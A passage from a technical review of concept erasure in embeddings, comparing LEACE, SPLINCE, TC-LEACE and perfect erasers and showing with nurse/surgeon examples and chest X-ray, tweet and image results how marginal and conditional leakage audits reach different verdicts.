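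Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With A = 0.90 and β = 0.6, the AUROC is 0.70 for pairs that follow the usual pattern and 0.98 for pairs that go against it. If the score had no gender offset before the erasure, its AUROC for occupation in the whole population falls from 0.90 to 0.77. As the association β approaches 1, the score loses its ability to separate the two people in a pair that follows the usual pattern.

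The loss applies to linear classifiers, the only ones that linear guardedness restricts. A nonlinear classifier may be able to undo the offset, as it can with the four values that LEACE produced above, but it can then usually recover gender too.

### Full independence and fair classification

Making E′ fully independent of gender does not avoid the conflict. He and colleagues proved that if E′ is independent of Z, and W is associated with Z, no score computed from E′ can both carry information about W and be independent of Z within each stratum of W. The proof replaces average scores with the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, and applies the same argument to every threshold. Unlike the linear result, it covers nonlinear scores.

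In research on fair classification, independence, also called demographic parity, means that a classifier's decisions do not depend on group membership. Separation, also called equalised odds, means that they do not depend on group membership among people with the same true label. He and colleagues equate their result with the known incompatibility between these two criteria. Here the classifier predicts occupation, the groups are women and men, and the true label is the person's actual occupation.

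Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. A classifier that satisfies separation labels a fraction *a* of the nurses and a fraction *b* of the surgeons as nurses, regardless of gender. It therefore labels 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* of the women and 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* of the men as nurses. Independence requires these two fractions to be equal, which is true only if *a* = *b*, and then the classifier's output does not depend on occupation.

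A classifier can satisfy independence and remain useful only by treating women and men in the same occupation differently. For example, if 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses and the rest are surgeons, it could label every woman and every male nurse correctly but label three quarters of the male surgeons as nurses, so that 80% of each gender is labelled a nurse. The label alone would then reveal nothing about gender, but any surgeon labelled a nurse would have to be a man.

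This classifier labels 700 of the 1,000 people correctly, and no classifier that satisfies independence can do better. If a classifier labels a share r of each gender as nurses, its error rate is at least |0.8 − r| among women and |0.2 − r| among men. These add up to at least 0.6, so the average error rate is at least 30%. He and colleagues cite Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2022) for the general point that parity constraints make some error unavoidable when the label is more common in one group than another.

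### The limits of perfect erasure

Some researchers nevertheless aim for full independence, because it protects against every attacker who has only the vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey et al., 2025) examines how much of the original information such an eraser can keep. The paper calls an eraser perfect if E′ has zero mutual information with the concept, and measures its utility by the mutual information between E′ and E. This measure does not assume a particular task, since the erased vectors should be usable for many.

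Their upper limit follows from the chain rule. The eraser computes E′ from E alone, so once E is known, E′ has nothing to add about gender, and I(E′;E,Z) = I(E′;E). Splitting the same total in the other order gives I(E′;Z) + I(E′;E|Z), where the first term is zero for a perfect eraser. Therefore

$$I(E';E)=I(E';E\mid Z)\le H(E\mid Z)$$

A perfect eraser can keep no more information about a vector than the uncertainty that remains about it once the person's gender is known. In the example population, vectors that record both gender and occupation contain 1.722 bits, and a perfect eraser can keep at most 0.722 of them. An eraser that keeps more must leak at least one bit about gender for each extra bit.

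Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also showed how to reach the limit in some cases. They assume a finite number of possible vectors, none of which occurs in more than one group, so the original vectors always reveal gender. If every group has the same list of probabilities, attached to different vectors, the eraser can map each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs so that each output has the same probability in every group.

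The nurses and surgeons satisfy this condition, since 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The eraser has to send female nurses and male surgeons to one output, and female surgeons and male nurses to the other. This is the mismatch marker from the previous section, which reveals gender only to a recipient who knows the occupation. Its utility reaches the theoretical maximum of 0.722 bits, but it reveals nothing about occupation, because 20% of each occupation are mismatches. A perfect eraser with maximum utility can therefore be useless for predicting occupation, the one task the user cares about, and still fail the conditional test completely.

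When the distributions do not match, the eraser cannot reach the limit. If only 70% of the men were surgeons, the eraser could send all the male surgeons to the first output, but it would also have to send a randomly chosen third of the male nurses there to reach 80%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose such assignments with minimum-entropy coupling, which pairs two distributions so as to lose as little information as possible. Finding the best pairing is computationally intractable in general, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it. The best shared distribution for the outputs is also unknown, so the researchers choose between the groups' own distributions and the result of a numerical search.

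On synthetic data with matching distributions, their eraser reached the limit. For real embeddings, they had to estimate each group's distribution from samples. They suspect this explains a slight loss of utility, and they acknowledge that it may be difficult when data are scarce. Perfect erasure is then guaranteed only to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

### SPLINCE and the covariance with the task

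Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep linear guardedness as the goal but protect the task explicitly. Their eraser, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), is a linear map P that satisfies two conditions. It removes the covariance with the concept, as LEACE does, and leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged:

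$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(E,Z)=0,\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(E,W)=\mathrm{Cov}(E,W)$$

Among the maps that satisfy both, SPLINCE changes the vectors least. For vectors centred on zero, the solution is

$$P=\Sigma^{1/2}\,V\,(U^{\top}V)^{-1}\,U^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

The outer factors handle the whitening, as in LEACE. The columns of U span the directions that LEACE keeps, which are perpendicular to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V span a space of the same dimension that contains the whitened task covariance. The middle factors move each point parallel to the concept direction until it reaches that space. LEACE is the case where V equals U. No solution exists if the concept and task covariances lie in the same direction, as they would if the vectors recorded only occupation.

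After LEACE edited the vectors that record gender and occupation, the average nurse was 0.64 above the average surgeon in the occupation coordinate, down from 1. SPLINCE restores the gap to 1 by stretching the whole coordinate, which also widens the gap between women and men in the same occupation from 0.6 to 0.94. He and colleagues showed that SPLINCE always keeps some covariance with gender within the strata when W and Z are associated. Because SPLINCE preserves the task signal by design, it can keep the gender means equal only by offsetting that signal within the strata.

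The rescaling often makes no difference to a classifier. Holstege and colleagues proved that two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without regularisation, the usual penalty on large weights. The classifier can adjust its weights to compensate for the different scale. SPLINCE can therefore outperform LEACE only when the retraining uses regularisation or when the classifier stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model.

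Holstege and colleagues have no theory that predicts when SPLINCE will do better in those cases, though they found gains in experiments where the association was strong. They also caution that SPLINCE can distort the vectors, because it prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping changes to the vectors small, and that it sometimes fails when applied to a model's middle layers.

### TC-LEACE and erasure within occupations

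TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which He and colleagues propose, gives up equal means in the whole population and aims for equal means within each stratum. It uses the LEACE formula with a different projection:

$$E'=E-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P_C\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,(E-\mu)$$

P_C projects the whitened vector onto the span of Σ^(−1/2)c₀ and Σ^(−1/2)c₁, the whitened covariances with gender among surgeons and among nurses. The formula therefore removes the covariance with gender that arises within occupations, but need not remove the part due to differences between occupations. For a binary concept and a binary correlate, it removes one or two directions.

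TC-LEACE is also ordinary LEACE applied to a two-part concept. One part is Z−ρ₁ for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and the other is Z−ρ₀ for surgeons and 0 for nurses. Each part measures how far a person's gender departs from the value expected for their occupation. TC-LEACE therefore changes the vectors less than any other affine map (a linear map plus a shift) that equalises the gender means within every stratum.

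In the example, women and men of the same occupation differ only in the gender coordinate, so TC-LEACE does not change the occupation coordinate. It replaces the gender coordinate with the share of women in the person's occupation, which is 0.8 for nurses and 0.2 for surgeons. Everyone in the same occupation then has the same vector.

| Occupation coordinate | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons | Women's average | Men's average |
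|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LEACE | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SPLINCE | 0.81 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TC-LEACE | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A linear probe on the TC-LEACE vectors predicts gender with an AUROC of 0.80, exactly the label-only baseline, so an audit that uses only the marginal measure would report a failure. He et al. showed that the vectors' remaining covariance with gender is always (ρ₁−ρ₀) times their covariance with occupation, which is the amount that vectors with no information about gender beyond occupation would have. TC-LEACE is unsuitable for hiding gender from someone who sees only the vectors.

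The guarantee covers only average differences within strata, so nonlinear probes may still detect gender there. Erasure can also reduce task accuracy if the directions that separate women from men within an occupation overlap with those that separate occupations. When gender and occupation are only weakly associated, LEACE can do little damage to the task signal, and TC-LEACE may delete one more direction for no benefit.

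Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples labelled with both the concept and the correlate, but afterwards a single map applies to every vector and needs no labels. Eid and colleagues use separate erasers, so the sender must know or predict the task label to choose between them. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples in every combination of concept and correlate. In the chest X-ray data, only 170 of 19,237 images show a chest tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of those were available for fitting each eraser. With vectors of 768 coordinates, so few examples give only a rough estimate of the direction to remove, and He and colleagues caution that the guarantee then holds only approximately for new images.

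## Testing on balanced and decorrelated data

The two measures conflict because occupation and gender are associated, so one response is to remove the association from the data. In a sample where women and men are equally likely to be nurses, knowing whether someone is a nurse gives no clue to their gender, so a probe that predicts gender must be using something else. Researchers can build such a sample from correlated data, but it represents an artificial population. A test on it can miss leaks and make erasure look much safer than it is in the real population.

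### Subsampling and reweighting

Subsampling discards people from the larger groups until the association disappears. In the population of 1,000, the smallest groups are the female surgeons and the male nurses, with 100 members each, so keeping 100 people from every group leaves 400. Reweighting keeps everybody but counts some people more than others. A person's weight is the share their group would have if occupation and gender were independent, divided by the share it actually has:

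$$\omega_{wz}=\frac{P(W=w)\,P(Z=z)}{P(W=w,\,Z=z)}$$

| Group | People | Left after subsampling | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 400 | 100 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Male surgeons | 400 | 100 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Female surgeons | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |

Unequal weights make averages less precise. The effective sample size, (Σω)²/Σω², is the number of equally weighted people that would give an equally precise average, assuming the averaged quantity has the same variance in every group. Here it is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640. When half the people are women and half are nurses, as here, subsampling keeps a fraction 1−|β| of the data, and reweighting gives an effective sample size that is a fraction 1−β² of the original. At β = 0.6 these fractions are 40% and 64%, and at β = 0.9 they are 10% and 19%.

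Either way, half of the nurses and half of the surgeons are women. Occupation alone therefore predicts gender with 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, and it provides 0 bits of information about gender.

Gender and occupation can be made independent without making the groups equal in size. The second population in the section on the label-only baseline had 200 female and 300 male nurses, and 50 female and 450 male surgeons. Keeping 50 women and 300 men in each occupation removes the association and leaves 700 people, while equal groups would leave only 200. Always guessing "man" is then right 86% of the time in the larger sample, so a probe's accuracy on it means little without that baseline for comparison.

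### Fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing it

Fitting the eraser on balanced data changes which direction it removes. The part of the covariance due to occupation disappears, because both occupations now have the same share of women. For vectors with one coordinate for gender and one for occupation, LEACE fitted on balanced data sets the gender coordinate to 0.5 for everyone and leaves the occupation coordinate unchanged. As with TC-LEACE, this preserves occupation but does not provide linear guardedness in the original population, where a linear probe can still predict gender from occupation.

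Balanced fitting is less thorough than TC-LEACE. It removes only the average difference between women and men across the occupations, so a signal that points in opposite directions among nurses and surgeons cancels out in the average and survives. Balancing also doesn't stop every eraser from destroying task information. INLP did so in Kumar and colleagues' experiments even when the two labels were uncorrelated.

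Balancing changes what the probe learns or what its score means, depending on whether the training or test data is balanced. Suppose the vectors record occupation and a trace of the word "she", which appears for 80% of the women and 20% of the men in both occupations. The table gives a linear probe's AUROC for predicting gender when it is trained and tested on each kind of data, both for these vectors and for vectors that record only occupation.

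| Training data | Test data | Occupation only | Occupation and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Original | Balanced | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Balanced | Original | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Testing on balanced data is enough to prevent a false alarm, because vectors that record only occupation then give an AUROC of 0.50 whatever the probe has learned. But a probe trained on the original population relies on occupation as much as on the trace, because both are equally good evidence there. On balanced test data, the half of its score that comes from occupation is noise, and its AUROC falls to 0.725. A probe trained on balanced data ignores occupation and reaches 0.80. With a fainter trace or fewer people, an auditor who trained the probe on the original population could miss a leak that balanced training would reveal.

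### Leaks that a balanced test misses

The chain rule relates what a balanced test measures to conditional information. Conditional minus marginal information equals I(W;Z|E′) − I(W;Z), and on balanced data the last term is zero. Therefore

$$I(E';Z\mid W)=I(E';Z)+I(W;Z\mid E')\;\ge\;I(E';Z)$$

On balanced data, marginal information never exceeds conditional information, and the two are equal only if occupation does not help predict gender once the vector is known.

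Balancing changes how many people are in each of the four groups but not how the vectors are distributed within a group. Women and men in the same occupation therefore have the same distribution of vectors in the balanced sample if and only if they do in the original population. So a signal on balanced data that sampling error cannot explain proves that the original vectors contain information about gender beyond what occupation provides. Finding no signal does not rule out such information. For example, in the balanced sample the mismatch marker, W XOR Z, carries no information about gender on its own, but it determines gender when combined with occupation.

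Less contrived vectors can also score too low. He and colleagues point out that the AUROC for the whole population can be lower than the conditional AUROC even when β is zero, for example when scores tend to be higher in one stratum than in the other. The score discussed earlier assigns 1 to male nurses, 2 to female nurses, 3 to male surgeons and 4 to female surgeons. It separates women from men perfectly within each occupation, but its AUROC on the balanced sample is 0.75 because every female nurse scores below every male surgeon.

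Adding the occupation to the probe's inputs solves this if the probe is nonlinear or trained separately for each occupation. Occupation alone doesn't predict the concept in balanced data, so whatever a probe can predict about the concept from the vector and the occupation together is conditional information.

Testing on balanced data can also reveal leakage that a linear probe misses on the original population. After LEACE was fitted on the original population, the occupation coordinate was 0.7 for female nurses, 1.3 for male nurses, −0.3 for female surgeons and 0.3 for male surgeons, and both genders averaged 0.5. In the balanced sample, women averaged 0.2 and men 0.8, and a new linear probe predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.75. Linear guardedness therefore depends on the mix of people in the data, so a hospital that fits an eraser on its own patients cannot assume that the guarantee will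 hold if a recipient selects a subset of them.

### Removing demographic signals from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared balanced and unbalanced data in an early test of adversarial training. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, to predict either the sentiment (positive or negative) of the emoji a tweet had contained or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They then trained an attacker, a small neural network, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the recurrent network's vectors. An earlier project had inferred the race labels from each author's location and choice of words, so the text was unusually informative about them.

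In the balanced version, each combination of task label and demographic group made up a quarter of the data. In the unbalanced version, 80% of the tweets with one task label came from one group, and 80% of those with the other label came from the other group. This is the same association as between the nurses and the surgeons, with β = 0.6. The network was trained on one version or the other, but the attacker was always trained and tested on balanced data. Otherwise, Elazar and Goldberg explained, the attacker could predict gender well by learning to predict sentiment.

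| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, balanced network | Unbalanced network | Balanced network with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 64.0% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 59.7% | 57.3% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The first column shows that the network encoded demographic information even when it could not help with the task. The second shows that the network generally encoded more when the information could help, though the difference for age was negligible. Because the task label could not help the attacker, the extra nine points for race in the sentiment task must come from other features of the text, presumably dialect.

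Adversarial training reduced the leak but did not end it. In the sentiment task with balanced data, the built-in adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, but a new attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in training. With unbalanced data, the new attacker reached 60.6%, and larger adversaries made the leak worse, with attackers reaching between 63.8% and 69.4%. Training against five adversaries at once reduced attacker accuracy the most in both settings, to 54.8% on balanced data and 58.6% on unbalanced data, but task accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 63.8% and from 79.5% to 71.5% respectively.

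These attackers saw the vectors without the task label, so by the inequality above their accuracy may understate what the vectors add to the label. Because of this gap, a classifier whose vectors reveal nothing about the protected attribute on balanced data satisfies independence but may violate separation, although an appendix to the paper claims it satisfies both. The proof shows only that the classifier's rates of a given decision, summed over the two task labels, are the same for both groups. The rates can still differ within each label. For example, if a classifier outputs the mismatch marker, its decisions are independent of gender overall but determined by gender among the nurses.

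### Balanced labels and unlabelled features

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the data stops image classifiers from encoding gender. Their classifiers named the objects in photos from COCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, or the activity in photos from imSitu. Dataset leakage, in their definition, is how accurately a trained attacker f can guess the gender of the person in a photo from its correct labels Y alone:

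$$\lambda_D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1\big[f(Y_i)=Z_i\big]$$

Dataset leakage is a label-only baseline for many labels at once. Model leakage, λ_M, is the accuracy of a second attacker that predicts gender from the classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels. Because a classifier's mistakes usually weaken the association with gender, Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted the correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier. They then measured dataset leakage again and subtracted the result from model leakage. They call the difference bias amplification.

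They then discarded images until, for every label, the ratio of the more common gender to the less common one was no higher than a chosen limit. All attackers were trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
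| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Dataset leakage at the classifier's accuracy | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Mean average precision on the task | 58.2 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 34.6 |

Balancing removed most of the dataset leakage but hardly changed bias amplification. It also discarded almost three quarters of COCO's images and lowered the classifier's precision by ten points.

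Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to features in the photos that correlate with gender but cannot be balanced because nobody has labelled them. In their example, a dataset has equal numbers of women and men cooking, but children often appear in the cooking photos and, across the whole collection, appear more often with women. A classifier that associates children with cooking will then label more women than men as cooking. Wang and colleagues did not test this by labelling the children. Part of the gap may also arise because the attacker on the labels saw a yes or no for each object, while the attacker on the classifier saw graded scores, which can hold more information. Unlabelled features are also a problem in principle for the biographies. After equalising the numbers of female and male nurses, the word "caring" would still be more common in the women's biographies.

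Combining balanced data with adversarial training reduced leakage and amplification more than either did alone. On COCO, model leakage was 54.9% and amplification was 2.5 points, compared with 64.9% and 4.6 points for adversarial training on the original data. Mean average precision was also lower, at 43.7 compared with 56.4.

Unlabelled features also disturb measurements of bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered features of test photos other than the person's gender, such as the background and lighting, and measured how the bias scores of vision-language models changed. Altering a feature tended to shift the scores more the better that feature predicted gender, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). Some models were far more sensitive than others to the same change.

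### Missing groups and the real population

Balancing needs examples in all four groups and is unreliable when any group is small. In the chest X-ray data, each test set has only 34 images that show a chest tube without a collapsed lung. Cutting every group to that size would leave 136 images. Reweighting would instead count each of the 34 about seven times, which would make the 285 images that show a tube as informative as about 49 equally weighted ones. If the 34 were missing, reweighting could not replace them, and there would be no data on such patients' vectors.

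A balanced test also does not describe the risk to the people in the real data. Vectors that record only occupation pass it, but a recipient who knows that most nurses in this population are women can still guess gender from them. The balanced sample also understates how confident a recipient can be about an individual. Suppose the recipient finds a trace of "she" in a nurse's vector. The probability that this nurse is a woman is 80% in the balanced sample but 94% in the original population, where a nurse was already likely to be a woman.

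### Training on two groups and testing on four

Some experiments deliberately leave two of the four groups out of the training data and include them in the test. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced such a design with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for correcting a classifier that has learned the wrong signal. The researchers trained a linear classifier on vectors from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. The training set contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly (|β| = 1), and no reweighting could separate gender from profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

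SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a combination of many features, or latents, only a few of which are active for any given input. Individual latents are often easy to interpret. The researchers found 67 that mattered to the classifier, inspected the texts that activated each one, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. They used no labels from the balanced set to do this.

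| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The second column of figures appears to score the profession classifier's predictions against the gender labels. If so, the first two columns determine the classifier's accuracy for people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and for those who don't, because a correct profession prediction agrees with gender for the first group and disagrees for the second. The original classifier was therefore right about 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of the rest, which closely matches the 24.4% for the worst group. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%.

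The 54.0% shows that the classifier had largely stopped relying on gender. The vectors may still have encoded gender, since nobody trained a new gender probe on them. Retraining provides somewhat stronger evidence that the gender signal had been weakened. The researchers retrained the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, where gender would have predicted the label as well as profession did, and it did not go back to using gender. Any remaining gender signal was probably harder to use than the professional one, but it could still have been present.

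*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reported a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy on the balanced set. In that version, the choice of latents depended on their effect on accuracy on that same set, so the test data were not independent of the edit.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the procedure into a benchmark for the autoencoders themselves, called spurious correlation removal. They kept the two-group training set and the balanced test set but replaced the human judge. In one version a language model decided which latents were irrelevant. In another, they trained a probe to predict gender and deleted the latents that contributed most to it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the deletion recovers:

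$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set, A_abl is its accuracy after the deletion, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession. For the SHIFT results above, the score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the language model's judgement were highly correlated (r = 0.81), so the version without it was a reasonable substitute. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the scores differed clearly between types of autoencoder.

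*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes this score, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to combinations of autoencoders. Chanin (2026) found the score unreliable in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He built synthetic vectors from 16,384 known features, so that he could measure how well each autoencoder had recovered them and compare this with its score. When he deleted the 10 latents most associated with the spurious feature, the rankings by recovery and by score had a correlation of 0.65. The correlation was −0.15 with 100 latents deleted and −0.64 with 500, so in both cases better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with 10 deleted, an artificial autoencoder that contained the exact true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

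On real vectors from Gemma-2-2B, the score with 500 latents fell as the autoencoders trained. It was also noisy, since repeated runs on the same autoencoder averaged 0.35, but two single runs would have to differ by 0.086 before the difference was reliable. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. His synthetic version needed examples containing both features, so he could not build a control from rare features, which hardly ever occurred together.

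The audit concerns the ranking of autoencoders, which does not affect the accuracy that SHIFT recovered on the balanced biographies. The score also has a more basic limit for any autoencoder. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which still reports the score, specifies that the biased probe is not retrained after the deletion. A score of 1 therefore means that one frozen classifier has regained its accuracy on the profession. A new probe might still predict gender, just as bias returned when Orgad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a classifier whose predictions had looked fair.

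Later work has also reduced the computation needed for the correction. SHIFT finds the relevant latents by estimating the effect of changing each one, which becomes computationally demanding for large models. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced this step with a sparse linear regression on recorded activations, which needs no such interventions. They report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with much less computation, on models with up to nine billion parameters.

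## How the measure changes the verdict on erasure methods

A few studies report both marginal and conditional results for the same erased vectors, so we can see when the choice of measure matters. On the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied, LEACE passes the marginal tests but fails the conditional one. On their face photos, the two measures give nearly the same result. Other published results, including several on the biographies, report only some of the figures needed for this comparison, though the missing ones can sometimes be calculated.

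### Chest X-rays that pass the marginal tests

The X-rays come from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of 19,237 images, 3,196 show a collapsed lung, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. The tube is the concept to erase, and the collapsed lung is its correlate. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, a difference β of about 0.77. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886, which is the label-only baseline.

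He and colleagues computed the vectors with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the eraser on one group of patients, trained the attacker on a second, and tested on a third. The attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. One version of the attacker saw only the vectors, and another also saw the true diagnosis.

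| AUROC | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vectors alone (marginal) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (conditional) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

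The attack on the original vectors exceeds the baseline, so they reveal more about the tube than the diagnosis does. After LEACE, the vectors pass both of the usual marginal audits. A linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must, and the best attack on new patients reaches 0.804, below the baseline of 0.886. A hospital that stopped there would conclude that the vectors reveal nothing about past treatment beyond the diagnosis.

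The conditional result contradicts this. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker still ranks a patient with a tube above one without 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77). To see how high this figure could get by chance, He et al. shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data. Nearly all the resulting AUROCs were below 0.58. LEACE left about 73% of the original conditional leakage, measured as the AUROC's excess over 0.5.

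Part of the remaining signal comes from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and applying it to another. To remove this effect, He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the released vectors themselves, which made the group means exactly equal. After LEACE, a logistic regression that knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, which equalises the means within each diagnosis, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak that LEACE leaves is therefore small but not a sampling artefact, and most of what the attacker recovers is nonlinear.

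LEACE also left conditional leakage in the vectors of two other image models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, with AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648. These figures probably understate the leakage. The attacker's validation data contained only one to nine images of a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to choose between the two attackers by conditional AUROC. He and colleagues chose by marginal AUROC instead, which in some rounds picked the weaker attacker. The neural network attacker alone reached 0.723 and 0.731, so a conditional audit can understate leakage if it uses a poor attacker.

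This is the study's only realistic privacy case, and it rests on one pair of labels from one hospital, with only 34 images in each test set that show a tube but no collapsed lung. He and colleagues had run exploratory analyses on the same images before they fixed their hypotheses, and one had already shown an attack falling below the baseline. The confidence intervals account for variation in which patients were in the test data, but not for variation from retraining the attackers.

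### An eraser that looks worse and works better

An auditor who compared only the marginal AUROCs would prefer LEACE, because the AUROC for predicting the tube is 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after TC-LEACE. But TC-LEACE is meant to keep the diagnosis, which is a strong predictor of the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two erasers are almost equal, with an AUROC 0.004 lower after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (95% interval from 0.021 lower to 0.014 higher).

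LEACE lowers the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs by 0.176, while TC-LEACE lowers it by 0.042. About 73% of LEACE's loss comes from pairs in which one patient has a tube and the other does not, as expected from the offset described in the section on conflicting measures. After LEACE, the probe ranks a collapsed lung without a tube above an image with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube in 81% of comparisons, but this falls to 61% for a collapsed lung already treated with a tube. On the original vectors, the treated cases were easier to detect (95% against 89%), probably because the probe used the tube as a shortcut.

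A neural network trained on the LEACE vectors loses only 0.021 on the same task, so LEACE has mostly hidden the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it. This also explains why LEACE does so well in the marginal audit. A linear probe's score for a collapsed lung predicts the tubes with an AUROC of 0.909 on the original vectors, but only 0.569 after LEACE. A hospital that chose LEACE would therefore lose much of its linear probe's accuracy to block a guess about the tubes that anyone who knows the diagnosis can still make.

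The claim that TC-LEACE leaks no more than LEACE is less certain for the other two models. Its conditional AUROC was higher than LEACE's by 0.025 for DINOv2 and 0.023 for BiomedCLIP, and neither interval included zero. Both differences are within the 0.0785 margin that He and colleagues had set for calling the erasers comparable. However, that margin comes from the shuffling test, so it is the smallest leak the data can reliably show, not the amount of extra leakage that would be acceptable. When the neural network was the only attacker, the differences shrank to 0.010 and 0.004, and the intervals included zero.

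When the erasers were fitted on the released vectors, TC-LEACE did better than LEACE on the conditional measure. On the RAD-DINO vectors, the neural network reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE, and the order was the same for the other two models. He and colleagues did not report task accuracy for this setting, because the task probes would have trained on the data used to fit the eraser. Neither eraser is adequate against a nonlinear attacker on either measure.

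### An eraser that adds information about the concept

Post-hoc orthogonalization, which other researchers proposed for protecting chest X-ray embeddings, makes conditional leakage worse. It uses regression to predict each coordinate from the protected attribute, then subtracts the predicted part. Unlike LEACE, it requires the attribute of every person whose vector it edits.

The population of 1,000 nurses and surgeons shows how this can go wrong, even if the vectors record nothing but occupation, as 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons. The women average 0.8 and the men 0.2, so the method subtracts 0.6 from every woman's vector:

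| | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The means are now equal, so the edited vectors are linearly guarded and pass a marginal linear audit. But the four groups have four different values, so a nonlinear probe can predict everyone's gender from the edited coordinate. Conditional information has risen from 0 to 0.722 bits, the most it can be in this population. Orthogonalization adds this information because it uses each person's gender to decide how to move their vector. LEACE cannot add it, because its output depends only on the original vector.

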